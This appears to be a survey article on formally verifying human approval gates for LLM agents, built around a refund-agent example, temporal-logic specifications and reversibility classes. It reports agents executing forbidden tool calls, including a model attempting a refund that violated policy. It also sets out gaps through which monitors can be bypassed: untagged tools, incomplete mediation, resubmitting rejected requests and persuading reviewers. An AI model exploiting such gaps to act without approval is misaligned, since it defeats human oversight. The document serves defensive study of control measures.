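# Formal verification of human approval gates in LLM agent workflows

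## What an approval gate is and what it means to prove one

An approval gate blocks an AI agent from taking a consequential action, such as a payment or a deletion, until a person approves it. An agent consists of a large language model (LLM), which chooses operations one after another to pursue a task, and the program that runs the model. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a stated requirement in every case, whereas testing covers only the cases someone runs. Researchers now apply it to approval gates to prove that no consequential action can happen without a valid approval. Most of this work dates from 2026 and is available as preprints that have not yet been peer reviewed.

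### The refund agent

For example, a shop might use an agent to answer customer mail. The agent has three tools: one reads a message, one looks up an order, and `refund(order, amount)` sends money back to the customer. The shop requires a person to approve every refund before the money goes out.

A customer writes that order 4417 arrived broken. The orchestrator, an ordinary program that passes model output to tools and decides which step comes next, sends the model this message and a description of the tools. The model can only produce text, so it asks for a look-up of order 4417 by writing a tool call, a structured request, typically a JSON object, that contains the name of an operation and its arguments. The orchestrator runs the look-up, adds the result to the conversation and queries the model again. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes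 this alternation of reasoning and acting as the agent's outer execution loop.

Some rounds later, the model's output contains `refund(4417, 60)`. Unlike a look-up, this call has an effect that the shop cannot undo on its own, so the gate holds the call and shows the order and the amount to a member of staff. If she approves it, the payment goes out. If she rejects it, the orchestrator returns a refusal to the model and the loop continues.

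Real gates look much like this. Cloudflare's documentation for agent developers, *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, describes a setting that marks a tool as requiring approval. When model-written code calls such a tool, the runtime records the operation and its arguments and pauses before the tool executes. Another function can pause a whole workflow for months while it waits for a decision. Few designs send every call to a person, though. In the pattern that Huang and Zhou catalogue, the program first applies rules that forbid some actions, then rules that allow low-risk ones, and sends only the rest to a person.

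### How common approval steps are

Approval steps are a standard feature of commercial agents. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 production systems as of April 2026, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Devin. It found that 15 had approval at run time, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted directories, and 14 let users write policies. Cloud providers also sell approval steps as a building block. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Amazon's Bedrock Agents offers plain confirmation of a proposed action and, for harder cases, a mode in which the person can change the parameters before execution.

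These counts show that a product ships the feature, not that people leave it on. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, long asked for approval before running commands or modifying files, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. By June 2026, a quarter of its interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. On several subscription plans, an automatic classifier now does much of the screening by default. Step-by-step approval is thus becoming less common in coding tools. A shop's refunds are different because there are fewer of them and each one costs money.

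### An instruction in the prompt and a gate in code

The easiest way to impose the shop's rule is to write "ask before refunding" into the prompt. The model receives that instruction as text alongside the customer's mail, which may contain a sentence such as "the manager has already approved this". The model's output depends on both, and nothing in the program prevents that output from being a refund call, which the orchestrator would then run. A proof that the instruction works would have to cover how a network with billions of parameters behaves on every possible message, and nobody knows how to write one. Wang and colleagues write that the instruction files that many coding agents read at start-up also rely on the model's compliance for enforcement, and that this is "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave".

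A gate in code is a condition in an ordinary program, such as one that blocks a refund call unless a valid approval for it exists. The program has a precise meaning, so the claim that no execution reaches the payment step without an approval is a mathematical statement, true or false. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), which deals with agents in data-sharing networks, uses the older term "regimented" for systems that make the violating action unavailable instead of punishing it afterwards.

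Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in practice in *LEANGUARD*. They used τ²-bench, a benchmark in which a simulated customer talks to an agent of a shop, an airline or a telecom company. The agent receives the company's policy in plain language. They rewrote the part of the policy that a program can enforce on tool calls as 45 formal rules, two of them stricter than the original. Then they ran five Qwen models, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, with and without a monitor that applied the rules. Without the monitor, the agents executed at least 33 forbidden calls that changed the company's records, and with it they executed none. Across its two configurations, the monitor stopped 1,702 calls, including retries and calls to tools the agent did not have. Of these, 338 would have made changes that the customer had not confirmed.

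The design should produce the zero, so the 33 is more informative. It comes from fairly small models of one family and may not carry over to stronger ones. But a lower rate in a stronger model would still be measured rather than proven, and the shop would learn of the exceptions only after money had left its account.

### The model as an unrestricted proposer

Because the language model is opaque, proofs about gates replace it with a component that may propose any call, with any arguments, at any time. The proof must show that the rule holds whatever this component does. The real model can do only some of what this component can do, so the proof also covers the real model.

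There are practical reasons to assume that an agent may make any tool call. *Beyond OAuth* (2026), which proposes an authorization protocol for agents, gives three: an attacker may have compromised the agent, the model may hallucinate, or a website may have injected instructions into what the model reads. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), a policy language with a verified core, requires the monitor to block a forbidden call even when the agent proposes it deliberately. The proof covers all of these cases in the same way, so the shop does not need to know whether a request for a refund of 6,000 came from an error, an attack or a deliberate choice by the agent. The proof also still holds if the shop replaces the model, provided that the gate and the tools do not change.

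The unrestricted proposer is also useful for exposing faults. Suppose the gate marks order 4417 as approved but does not clear the mark after the payment. A well-behaved agent calls `refund` once, and every test passes. The unrestricted proposer calls it again, the second payment goes out on the old approval, and the attempted proof fails at that step.

The proposer must not be able to approve its own calls. In Agenra the agent may request calls but may not change the policy or issue approvals. The runtime of Sankar and colleagues treats each proposed call as untrusted data and never accepts text inside a tool's output as evidence, so a note claiming that the customer has agreed has no effect. An agent can still persuade the person who approves. *Subjects, Not Authors* points out that barring an agent from producing the authorizing document does not stop it from writing the text that a person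 then approves.

### Traces, monitors and the trusted base

A proof about an approval gate is a proof about traces. A trace is the ordered record of events in one run. For order 4417, the trace might be: message read, order looked up, refund of 60 proposed, refund of 60 approved, refund of 60 paid. The shop's rule is that in every possible trace, each refund payment has a matching approval before it.

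This makes the rule a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens, so any violation shows in a finite trace. Once an unapproved payment has occurred, nothing later in the run can repair the violation. "Every approved refund eventually reaches the customer" is not a safety property, because however long the customer has waited, the money might still come. A program can check a refund call against a safety property as soon as the call arrives, because the check depends only on what has already happened. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a preprint survey of 38 studies, expresses such requirements in temporal logic, a notation for the order of events in time.

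A safety property doesn't require any work to get done, so a gate that refuses every refund satisfies the shop's rule. Shivakumar and colleagues search their policies for both forbidden executions and useful completions, because a policy that blocked everything would also fail the task.

The monitor is the component that checks each tool call against a policy and allows or denies it. The idea goes back to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, James P. Anderson's 1972 report for the US Air Force. It addressed computers shared by several people, one of whom might write hostile programs. Anderson proposed a "reference monitor" that would check every attempt by a program to reach data or devices, and he set three requirements for the mechanism that implements it. The system must invoke it on every access, nobody may be able to tamper with it, and it must be small enough to analyze and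 test completely.

All three conditions apply to the refund agent, with an unpredictable model in place of the hostile program. If the agent can also reach the payment service through a general command line, the gate is not always invoked. Anderson's condition that it must be is now called complete mediation. If the agent can edit the file that holds the approvals, the gate is not tamper-proof. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) lists complete mediation and monitor integrity among the assumptions of its theorem, and most of this literature also assumes them rather than proving them. Formal proof has eased the requirement that the gate be small more than it has the other two, since a proof can cover more behaviour than a human reader or a test suite.

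The proof covers only part of the software, so some components must still be trusted. The trusted base is every component that must behave correctly for the proof to hold of the real system. In Agenra, a compiled core with proved functions checks the calls, but the Python code that translates policies and carries messages to the core remains trusted, as do the compiler and the tools themselves. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, describes a design for human approvals with four trusted components, including the ledger that stores approvals and the adapter that performs the final action. The agent and the ordinary orchestration logic are outside the trusted base. An attacker who takes over either can prevent a refund but cannot forge an approval for one, as long as only the adapter holds the payment credential.

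### Four methods of proof

**Model checking** checks whether a system, described as states and transitions, satisfies a given property. For the refund gate, a state might record whether each of two orders has a request pending, approved or paid. The checker visits every reachable state. If it finds a violation, it returns a trace showing how it happens, such as one approval followed by two payments. Otherwise, no run of the description breaks the property. This exhaustive search needs a finite description, so a proof for two orders does not by itself cover two thousand. The description also has to match the system. General-purpose checkers such as SPIN and NuSMV require somebody to translate an agent workflow by hand, whereas *Agentproof* (2026) extracts the workflow graph automatically and looks for defects such as a missing human gate.

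**Theorem proving** removes the limit on size but takes more work. Lean, the system that recurs most often here, is both a programming language and a proof checker. The gate's author defines it in Lean, states a theorem about it and supplies a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the definitions for all orders, all amounts and histories of any length. Sankar and colleagues proved in this way that their monitor's evaluator agrees with a separate formal reading of the policy on every history, and a script rejects any theorem that relies on `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. It does not matter who wrote a proof, because the kernel rejects incorrect ones, and *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) has language models write proofs for this reason. The kernel cannot check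 whether the theorem expresses what the shop wanted.

**Constraint solving** usually means SMT, short for satisfiability modulo theories. An SMT solver takes a formula over numbers, strings and true-or-false values and searches for values that make it true. To verify the gate, we ask the solver for a counterexample, meaning an order, an amount and an approval record for which the gate allows the refund although no approval for that order and amount exists. If the gate compares order numbers but not amounts, the solver will find one, such as an approval for 60 and a call for 600. A result of "unsatisfiable" proves that no counterexample exists, however large the amounts. Solvers can also return "unknown" or run out of time, and neither counts as a proof. The method suits a single decision or a fixed number of steps better than a run of unlimited length.

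**Protocol provers** are relevant when the approval travels over a network, say as a signed message from the reviewer's phone to the payment service. The best-known ones, Tamarin and ProVerif, take rules for what each party sends and receives, plus a security property, and assume an attacker who can intercept, alter and replay messages. *Understanding the Usability of Cryptographic Verification Tools* (2026) describes how they make this tractable by treating encryption and signatures as symbols with fixed rules. The attacker therefore cannot forge a signature without the key, and the model leaves out weaknesses in the actual bits. *PRA-TLS* (2026), which uses Tamarin, explains that within this model a property proved in Tamarin holds for an unlimited number of sessions running at once.

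Even so, the results counted in a tally from such a tool don't all mean the same thing. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) reports 529 Tamarin lemmas about four protocols that agents use to make payments. Tamarin verified 159 of them for all traces. It falsified 101, as the analysts intended, and each of those is machine-checked evidence that a protocol as modelled permits some unwanted behaviour. The other 269 show only that the model can run or can reach some chosen situation. They are included because a model in which no payment can happen would satisfy every safety property.

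## Stating the requirement as a formal property

All four methods need the shop's rule as a formula. Several formulas fit the sentence "A person approves every refund before the money goes out", and some of them permit payments that the shop would consider violations.

The usual notation is temporal logic, which Dantas and colleagues describe as the dominant specification language for LLM agents. One of their examples, `G(¬auth ⇒ ¬access)`, forbids access to data in any state where the agent is not authenticated. The shop could adapt it by replacing "auth" with "approved" and "access" with "refund". This would leave difficult questions implicit, such as which refund "approved" covers and what sets it back to false. Formulas about events make those questions explicit, because approvals, refunds and withdrawals all appear in the trace in order. Below, the event `act` is a refund going out,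 and the event `approve` is a staff member approving one. Each position in the trace holds one event.

### Precedence

The simplest version of the rule is:

`(¬act) W approve`

The sign `¬` means "not", and `W` means "weak until". A formula `p W q` holds if `p` is true at every position before the first `q`, or at every position if `q` never occurs. So no refund goes out before the first approval, and none goes out in a run without an approval. The ordinary "until", written `U`, would also require an approval to occur eventually, which the shop doesn't need.

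The same rule can look backwards from the refund:

`G(act → O approve)`

Here `G` means "at every position", `→` means "if … then", and `O`, short for "once", means "now or at some earlier position", so the formula means that whenever a refund goes out, an approval has already occurred. The two formulas hold of exactly the same traces, but the backward-looking one suits a gate better because it refers only to the past.

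Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett named this pattern "precedence" in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (1999). A typical use is to require that a system grant a lock only in response to a request. They wanted to spare engineers from writing temporal logic from scratch, which can be difficult. For example, the rule that a lift may arrive at a floor at most twice between the call and the opening of its doors takes five nested untils. They collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, in areas from avionics to databases, and found that 92% matched a pattern in their small catalogue.

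Dwyer and colleagues also point out that precedence does not pair the events one to one. This is a serious gap for the shop, because a single approval would permit every later refund in the run. In the trace `approve(4417, 60)`, `act(4417, 60)`, `act(5203, 900)`, nobody approved the refund of 900, yet the formula holds because `O approve` stays true once anyone has approved anything.

### Arguments

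The approval must therefore be for the same refund:

`∀x: G(act(x) → O approve(x))`

The sign `∀` means "for all", and `x` stands for the arguments of the call, here the order and the amount. The payment of 900 now violates the formula because no approval of that amount for order 5203 comes before it.

`x` can easily contain too little. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang et al., 2025) discusses a benchmark task in which a customer returns an order bought by credit card and wants the refund sent to a PayPal account. The policy in the agent's prompt allowed refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to pay the PayPal account. If `x` contains the order and the amount but not the destination, a reviewer's approval also covers the payment to PayPal, even if the reviewer assumed that the money would go back to the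 card.

The formula must also compare all the arguments with the same approval. Suppose the shop instead writes two rules, one requiring a refund approval for this order and the other requiring a refund approval for this amount. Approvals of 60 for order 4417 and 600 for order 5203 would then permit a refund of 600 for order 4417.

Plain temporal logic has no `∀x`. Its basic statements are true or false and carry no values, so tools create a separate copy of the formula for each value that appears. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi et al., 2026) does this for written company procedures, such as a travel manual that requires a distance check before any booking. It tracks each pair of cities separately, so a check of the distance from Toronto to Chicago does not permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal.

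### Single use

The trace `approve(4417, 60)`, `act(4417, 60)`, `act(4417, 60)` satisfies the argument formula, although the customer receives the money twice. Counting rules it out:

`on every prefix of the trace, for all x: #act(x) ≤ #approve(x)`

A prefix is the trace up to some point, and `#` counts events. The condition has to hold on every prefix, not only on the full trace, because a refund followed by a late approval would give equal totals at the end.

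This condition goes beyond temporal logic. A temporal formula can distinguish only finitely many situations, whereas the number of unused approvals has no upper limit. The shop can avoid the count by giving each approval a number `i` that the refund must carry:

`∀i, x: G(act(i, x) → O approve(i, x))`, and for each `i` at most one `act` with that number

Dwyer and colleagues' catalogue also includes "at most once", as a case of "bounded existence". For each number, a program needs to store only whether the corresponding approval is open or used.

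If every approval has a new number, counting and numbering permit the same refunds, because one can match the first refund of `x` with the first approval of `x`, the second with the second, and so on. If the number belongs to the request instead, the two methods can permit different refunds. For example, when a reviewer clicks twice and the system records two approvals, counting permits two payments, but numbering permits only one because both approvals have the same number.

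Single use limits each approval to one refund, but the same order can receive a second refund with a second approval. A shop that wants to prevent this needs another rule. The retail policy of Sankar and colleagues includes a rule of this kind, which lets an agent modify an order only once, even if the customer confirms another change. It is one of their two stricter rules, and 158 of the calls that their monitor stopped violated it.

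Security protocol researchers met the same problem earlier. An attacker who records a valid payment message can send it again, and a bank that checks only whether the message is genuine will pay twice. Lowe (1997), in *A Hierarchy of Authentication Specifications*, distinguished two properties. Non-injective agreement means that whenever one party completes a run of the protocol, apparently with a certain partner, that partner has earlier taken part in a run with the same data. Injective agreement also requires each completed run to correspond to a different run by the partner. If we treat the payment service as the completing party and the reviewer as the partner, the argument formula is non-injective agreement on `x`, and the single-use formula is injective agreement.

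*Theory a0n_agree*, which formalizes the non-injective version in the proof assistant Isabelle, restricts the property to honest parties and uncorrupted data. The same restriction applies to the shop, because if an attacker takes over a reviewer's account and uses it to approve a refund, the trace contains a matching approval and the formula still holds.

Agreement also doesn't restrict when the approval was given. *Injective synchronisation* studies a stronger property, which requires messages to be exchanged exactly as the protocol prescribes. Checking this property can reveal preplay attacks, in which an attacker obtains a valid answer before the party that needs it has asked. In the shop, the equivalent is an approval that someone recorded before the agent proposed the refund. None of the formulas so far mentions proposals, so the shop would have to add `G(approve(i, x) → O propose(i,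 x))` to rule this out.

### Withdrawal and rejection

Suppose the member of staff approves the refund for order 4417, notices that the customer already received one last week, and withdraws the approval. If the refund goes out anyway, the trace is `approve(4417, 60)`, `revoke(4417, 60)`, `act(4417, 60)`. An approval for the right order and amount did occur, and nobody has used it before, so all the formulas above hold. Withdrawal needs another operator:

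`∀x: G(act(x) → (¬revoke(x) S approve(x)))`

The formula `p S q`, read "p since q", holds if `q` was true at some position up to now and `p` has been true at every position after it. A refund therefore needs an approval with no withdrawal after it, and if an approval is withdrawn, a new one makes the refund possible again. Any trace that satisfies this formula also satisfies the argument formula, so the shop can use this formula in place of the argument formula.

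The withdrawal formula and the count together still leave a gap. In the trace `approve(x)`, `revoke(x)`, `approve(x)`, `act(x)`, `act(x)`, the person has withdrawn one approval and given another, so one refund should go out. Both refunds satisfy the withdrawal formula, because the second approval came after the withdrawal. The count is also satisfied, with two approvals and two refunds, because it still includes the approval that the person withdrew. Numbers solve the problem:

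`∀i, x: G(act(i, x) → (¬revoke(i) S approve(i, x)))`, and for each `i` at most one `act` with that number

If the refunds carry no approval number, a single formula can cover both conditions:

`∀x: G(act(x) → Y((¬act(x) ∧ ¬revoke(x)) S approve(x)))`

`Y` means "at the previous position" and `∧` means "and". The formula requires that there has been neither a refund of `x` nor a withdrawal since some approval of `x`. This version treats two unused approvals of the same refund as one, which most shops would probably prefer.

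The withdrawal formula depends on the presence of an approval and the absence of a withdrawal. Losing the record of an approval makes the gate wrongly refuse a refund, which is an inconvenience, but losing the record of a withdrawal is worse because the formula still holds and the money goes out. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen et al., 2026), a monitor for the add-on skills that agents load, assumes that the trace is complete because a conclusion from the absence of an event is sound only if the record has no gaps.

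Rejection seems to need no formula, since a rejected refund has no approval. It matters when an approval for the same refund exists as well, for example because two members of staff looked at the request and disagreed. The shop has to decide which of them prevails. If a rejection should cancel earlier approvals but not later ones, it can work like a withdrawal:

`∀x: G(act(x) → (¬(revoke(x) ∨ reject(x)) S approve(x)))`

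The sign `∨` means "or". If a rejection should be final, the formula is `∀x: G(reject(x) → G ¬act(x))`. This formula blocks the refund even if the customer later sends a photograph of the broken goods and the manager agrees to pay. If requests are numbered, the shop can make a rejection final for one request and still consider a new one. Neither choice limits how often the agent may ask for approval, so an agent that resubmits a rejected refund until somebody approves it satisfies every formula in this section.

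### Six refund traces

The table shows whether each formula, checked separately, holds on traces for order 4417, where 60 and 600 are amounts. The last column covers the numbered formula with withdrawal, and "Violated" there means that the formula fails no matter which approval numbers the refunds carry.

| Trace | Precedence | Arguments | Single use (count) | Withdrawal | Numbered approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
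| approve 60, refund 60 | holds | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| refund 60, approve 60 | violated | violated | violated | violated | violated |
| approve 60, refund 600 | holds | violated | violated | violated | violated |
| approve 60, refund 60, refund 60 | holds | holds | violated | holds | violated |
| approve 60, withdraw 60, refund 60 | holds | holds | holds | violated | violated |
| approve 60, withdraw 60, approve 60, refund 60, refund 60 | holds | holds | holds | holds | violated |

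### How agent languages write the rule

Developers of agents rarely write these formulas directly. Agent-C, the system of Kamath and colleagues, has a predicate called `Before`. Its trace contains only tool calls, so the approval has to appear as a call too. If a tool named `ask_approval` returns the reviewer's decision, the shop's rule looks roughly like this:

```
Before(
  refund(order = o1, amount = a1), True,
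  f:ask_approval(order = o2, amount = a2),
  o1 == o2 && a1 == a2 && output(f) == "approved"
)
```

The first line inside the brackets selects the calls that the rule governs, and `True` selects all of them. The remaining lines describe the earlier call that must exist. Without the condition on the output, a request that the reviewer rejected would satisfy the rule. Agent-C translates the predicate into a first-order formula, the argument formula: for every time `t` with a refund call, there is an earlier time `t'` with a matching approval call. One approval can satisfy the formula for any number of refunds, because they can all share the same `t'`.

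`Before` also cannot express that an event must not happen between the two calls. A rule can instead use `state()`, which reads a value from the tools through a function that their developers supply. The shop could provide a function that reports whether an unused, unwithdrawn approval exists. The single-use and withdrawal conditions would then be in that function's code instead of the formula, and somebody would have to verify them there. Kamath and colleagues also assume that no other process in the runtime changes the tools' state. That assumption may not hold if reviewers can withdraw approvals while the agent is running.

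LeanGuard, the monitor of Sankar and colleagues, has the operators needed for withdrawal. `ONCE` corresponds to `O`, `SINCE` to `S` and `PREVIOUS` to `Y`. In a simplified notation, the shop would attach one of these requirements to the refund tool:

```
ONCE  w (approve x)
SINCE w (not (revoke x)) (approve x)
```

The `w` is a time window. If it is ten minutes, an approval expires after ten minutes even if nobody withdraws it. One of the policies that Sankar and colleagues tested sets this limit for confirmations. The rule needs no `G`, because the monitor evaluates it at every call. A scope can restrict the history to events about the same customer or order, so that `PREVIOUS` refers, for example, to the last event for order 4417 rather than the last event overall.

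Sankar and colleagues give these operators a precise meaning by reversing the history. Their Lean library for temporal logic has operators that look forward, such as "finally" and "until". With the newest event first, a step forward in the list is a step back in time, so "finally" means `ONCE` and "until" means `SINCE`. For single use, the policy checks whether the record of a confirmation is still unused, rather than using one of the operators. The soundness theorem covers that check.

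Anand and colleagues use `W`, as in the first formula of this section. VIGIL has the forms `prec` for precedence and `until` for intervals. With `until`, the shop can forbid refunds after a withdrawal until a new approval occurs. Combined with `prec`, this rule is equivalent to the formula with `S`. However, Li and colleagues define shared values only between two patterns that each mention the value once. The order and the amount would therefore have to be represented by one value, such as a request number. Tying a withdrawal, an approval and a refund to the same request would also require an extension of `until`.

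### Vacuity, possibility and liveness

An agent that does nothing satisfies every formula above, as does a gate that refuses every refund. Each formula has the form "if a refund goes out, then …", so it holds vacuously when no refund goes out.

Sankar and colleagues ran one experiment close to this case. They used DTap, a benchmark that mixes ordinary tasks with attacks on the agent, and let the agents read records but gave no permission or confirmation for any change. Without the monitor, the agents completed 66.6% of the ordinary travel tasks and 86.7% of the finance tasks. With it, they completed none in either area. Direct attacks, which put the malicious instruction in the request itself, also stopped succeeding in both areas. In travel, 9.7% of indirect attacks, which reach the agent through material it reads, still succeeded. These did their harm through the agent's reply, such as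 a request for card details, and the monitor checks only tool calls. In telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely need a change, the completion rate stayed at about 75%. Sankar and colleagues therefore treat the attack rates of zero in areas that need changes as an upper bound on the protection such a policy gives.

A formula can also hold vacuously because of a wrong name. If the rule refers to `refund` but the event appears in the log as `issue_refund`, the condition is never true, so the formula holds even when unapproved payments go out. VIGIL guards against this by taking its vocabulary from the recorded run. It marks as unsupported any part of a policy that it cannot match to that vocabulary.

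A proof of the gate therefore needs a second check, which shows that an approved refund can still happen. The temporal formulas used so far describe all runs of a system, but this check must show that a suitable run exists. Branching-time logics can express this because, as Dantas and colleagues explain, they quantify over several possible futures. In computation tree logic, for example, `EF act(x)` means that some run reaches the refund. If a checker handles only formulas about all runs, one can use it to try to prove `G ¬act(x)`. The proof should fail, and the counterexample is a run in which the refund goes out. If the precedence formula also holds, that run must contain an approval before the refund.

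One such run is weak evidence, because a gate that pays refunds of 60 and blocks all others would pass. A stronger version is:

`∀x: AG(open(x) → EF act(x))`

`AG` means "in every reachable state", and `open(x)` means that `x` has an approval that has not been used or withdrawn. The refund must remain possible from every reachable state where `open(x)` holds.

The liveness claim that every approved refund eventually goes out is different:

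`∀x: G(open(x) → F act(x))`

`F` means "now or at some later position", and the formula must hold on every run. Dwyer and colleagues call this pattern "response". The gate alone can't guarantee that the formula holds. The unrestricted proposer may never make the refund call, and the real model may fail to make it, so a proof would need an assumption about the model's behaviour. It would also have to assume that the payment service works and that the reviewer doesn't withdraw the approval. The shop may not want the guarantee, since an approval permits a refund but doesn't require one.

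Some systems also require the agent to act. Anand and colleagues' precedence rule would let an agent check the distance and then stop without booking anything, and they found that unguarded agents often never book. They therefore add a formula with `F` ("eventually") that requires a successful booking. Each run is finite, so "eventually" means before the run ends, and the system blocks the call that ends the run until a booking has succeeded. It can also point the agent to the next step, but the booking still depends on the model and the travel service.

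Agent-C has a separate predicate, `Seq`, for the same purpose. `Seq` requires both calls to occur, in order, so it is false of a finished run without a refund, whereas `Before` is true of that run. During a run, Agent-C allows a call if some continuation of the trace would satisfy the specification. The continuation only has to be logically consistent with the events so far, so the agent and its tools may be unable to produce it.

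## Deciding which actions need approval

The formulas for the shop's rule all mention an event `act`, which so far meant a refund going out. An agent with many tools needs a decision about which calls count. If `C(x)` means that call `x` needs approval, the argument formula becomes:

`∀x: G((call(x) ∧ C(x)) → O approve(x))`

The monitor gets `C` from a table, a set of rules or the tool's description. Suppose the shop adds a tool `store_credit(customer, amount)` and nobody enters it in the table. `C` is then false for every call to that tool, so the formula holds while the agent gives away credit without approval. A proof checker still accepts the proof, because the proof takes `C` as given.

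Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, express this as a bound on the probability that a gate allows an unsafe call:

`P(unsafe call allowed) ≤ P(wrong facts) + P(unsafe call allowed | correct facts)`

The facts are what the gate receives about a call, such as its risk tag or the sensitivity of the data. A proof can reduce to zero the probability that the gate errs when the facts are correct, but it doesn't change the probability that the facts are wrong. In the paper's own test workload, 128 events were external side effects that lacked the required approval. The runtime let seven of them through, mainly because the actions had no risk tag.

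### Reversible and irreversible calls

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) classifies calls by whether the runtime can undo them. The paper is about skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend what an agent can do. Each skill has a signed manifest that lists the capabilities it needs from a fixed set of nine. The nine include reading a file, contacting a network host, starting a program, publishing to a channel and making a payment. Reversible and irreversible file writes are separate capabilities, named `fs.write.rev` and `fs.write.irrev`.

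A call's tag, reversible or irreversible, depends on how the runtime carries out the call. A file write is reversible if it goes through the runtime's transaction buffer, which holds the change in memory and then commits it or rolls it back, and irreversible if it bypasses the buffer. Because the runtime chooses the route, tagging a write does not require working out its effects from the file system, which exposes too little information for that. Reversible calls run through the buffer without a prompt, while irreversible calls go to the gate, where a component called the broker approves or denies them. The broker can be a person at a terminal, a policy file, a remote service or a rule that denies everything.

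Sending an email clearly needs approval because it is irreversible. The runtime cannot retrieve a message from someone else's inbox, and holding the message in an outbox first would only postpone the irreversible step.

Whether overwriting a file is reversible is less clear. Metere's table lists overwriting as irreversible, along with deletion and truncation, but under his route rule an overwrite through the buffer is reversible. He probably intends the route rule, since he uses it to define the tag. Even then, undoing a committed change requires a saved copy, and restoring that copy can destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi (2026) tested this in *Can You Undo It?* on small text files in which an agent had edited one paragraph and a colleague had then edited another. Restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's edit in all four variants of the file. A three-way merge removed only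 the agent's edit, but when both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged.

Whether a change to a remote database is reversible depends on who controls the transaction. Metere counts a database transaction with rollback as reversible and a change to a remote object that the runtime cannot snapshot as irreversible. Many tools commit the change themselves. Waghmare and Sufi tested a tool for SQLite, a local database, and found that it had already committed each update when it returned, so a later `ROLLBACK` had nothing to undo. They could restore a row from saved values only if nobody had changed it since. With a remote database, another program may also have acted on the new value. If the shop's mail system sends a confirmation for every new row, writing the row is as irreversible as sending the email.

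The vocabulary also requires judgement, because the capability `tool.invoke(name)` covers any tool registered with the runtime, whatever it does. If the shop registers `store_credit` this way, somebody must still tag it correctly.

A reversible action can still cause harm. The shop can correct a wrong price, but it can't undo the orders that customers placed while that price was displayed. Huang and Zhou therefore classify actions by impact as well as by reversibility. They warn that a coarse classification blocks safe actions, while a very fine one is hard to maintain.

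### More than two classes

Waghmare and Sufi replace the two-way split with five classes:

| Class | Can the effect be undone? | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside changes | Act |
| R1, restorable | Yes, exactly, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A further action gives an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
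| R3, hard to recover | Only with a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | No, for example after disclosure to outsiders | Never act autonomously |

A tool's class can depend on its arguments, so a tool with a strict class in general can have a milder one for narrowly defined harmless uses. These exceptions need care because even a database query that looks like a read, such as one that begins with `SELECT`, can call functions that change data.

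The classes are hard to apply consistently. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools, and Sufi then rated a sample with help from an AI system. Of his 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft and 67 were stricter. This was not an independent review, and some of the disagreement came from unclear definitions, such as whether to count incidental notifications. The right class can also depend on circumstances that are not clear from a tool's name. For example, text typed into a simple form survived closing and reopening a browser tab in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari.

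A runtime can also derive a tool's class from its code. In *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026), an agent runtime written in Lean, a tool can affect the outside world only through a fixed set of effect classes, such as writing files or pushing to a Git server. Each effect class has a declared level of reversibility, and a tool gets the level of the least reversible class it uses. If a tool is declared more reversible than its effects allow, the runtime will not start. This prevents a tool's developer from mislabelling it, but people still declare the levels of the effect classes.

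L3M also lets some irreversible calls run without review. A person can restrict a tool in advance, for example to named Git servers, and the runtime then treats that restriction as approval for every push to those servers.

### Deny, approve automatically, ask a person

Once calls are classified, the monitor needs rules for handling them. Huang and Zhou's approval gate applies prohibitions first, then automatic approvals, and sends the remaining calls to a person. This order matters when a call matches more than one rule. Suppose the shop forbids refunds to any account other than the original one and automatically approves refunds of up to 20. A refund of 15 to a new PayPal account matches both rules. The monitor blocks it because the prohibition comes first, but would approve it if the order were reversed. Because human review comes last, a reviewer never sees a forbidden call and cannot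 approve one by mistake.

Tripathi and colleagues' authorization algorithm also checks for reasons to deny a call before it considers approval. It denies the call if it fails a check of the user's role, the agent's list of permitted tools, the data policy or the budget. It then checks whether the call needs an approval that is missing, and if not, the call runs. Their accompanying code sketch uses a different order, in which a call that fails the role check can come back as "requires approval". The call would still fail the role check after approval, so a person would be asked about a call that can never run.

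The two designs treat unclassified calls differently. Huang and Zhou's rules send a call to a person if it matches neither a prohibition nor an automatic approval. Tripathi and colleagues' algorithm denies a tool that is missing from the agent's list, but it lets a listed tool run if nobody has marked it as needing approval, so a missing risk tag leads to an unapproved action.

The safer default is to put an unknown tool in the strictest class. Waghmare and Sufi assign it R4, and Eisenach and colleagues treat an unregistered effect as irreversible and unlimited. Metere gives two answers for a capability that a skill did not declare. In his description of the manifest, the gate denies it, but under his rules for the gate, an irreversible call of this kind goes to the broker, which may ask a person. Denial is safer for the shop. Asking a person keeps the tool usable, but the reviewer may have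 no more information about it than the monitor has.

This default affects a large share of tools. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets developers mark a tool as read-only or destructive. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no such marks on 1,626 of 2,766 tools. Where marks exist, they may not lead to the right decision. Waghmare and Sufi derived classes from the marks on 481 tools and compared them with their own draft labels. Based on the marks, 20 tools would have run without the approval required by the labels, and 41 others would have needed approval when the labels required none.

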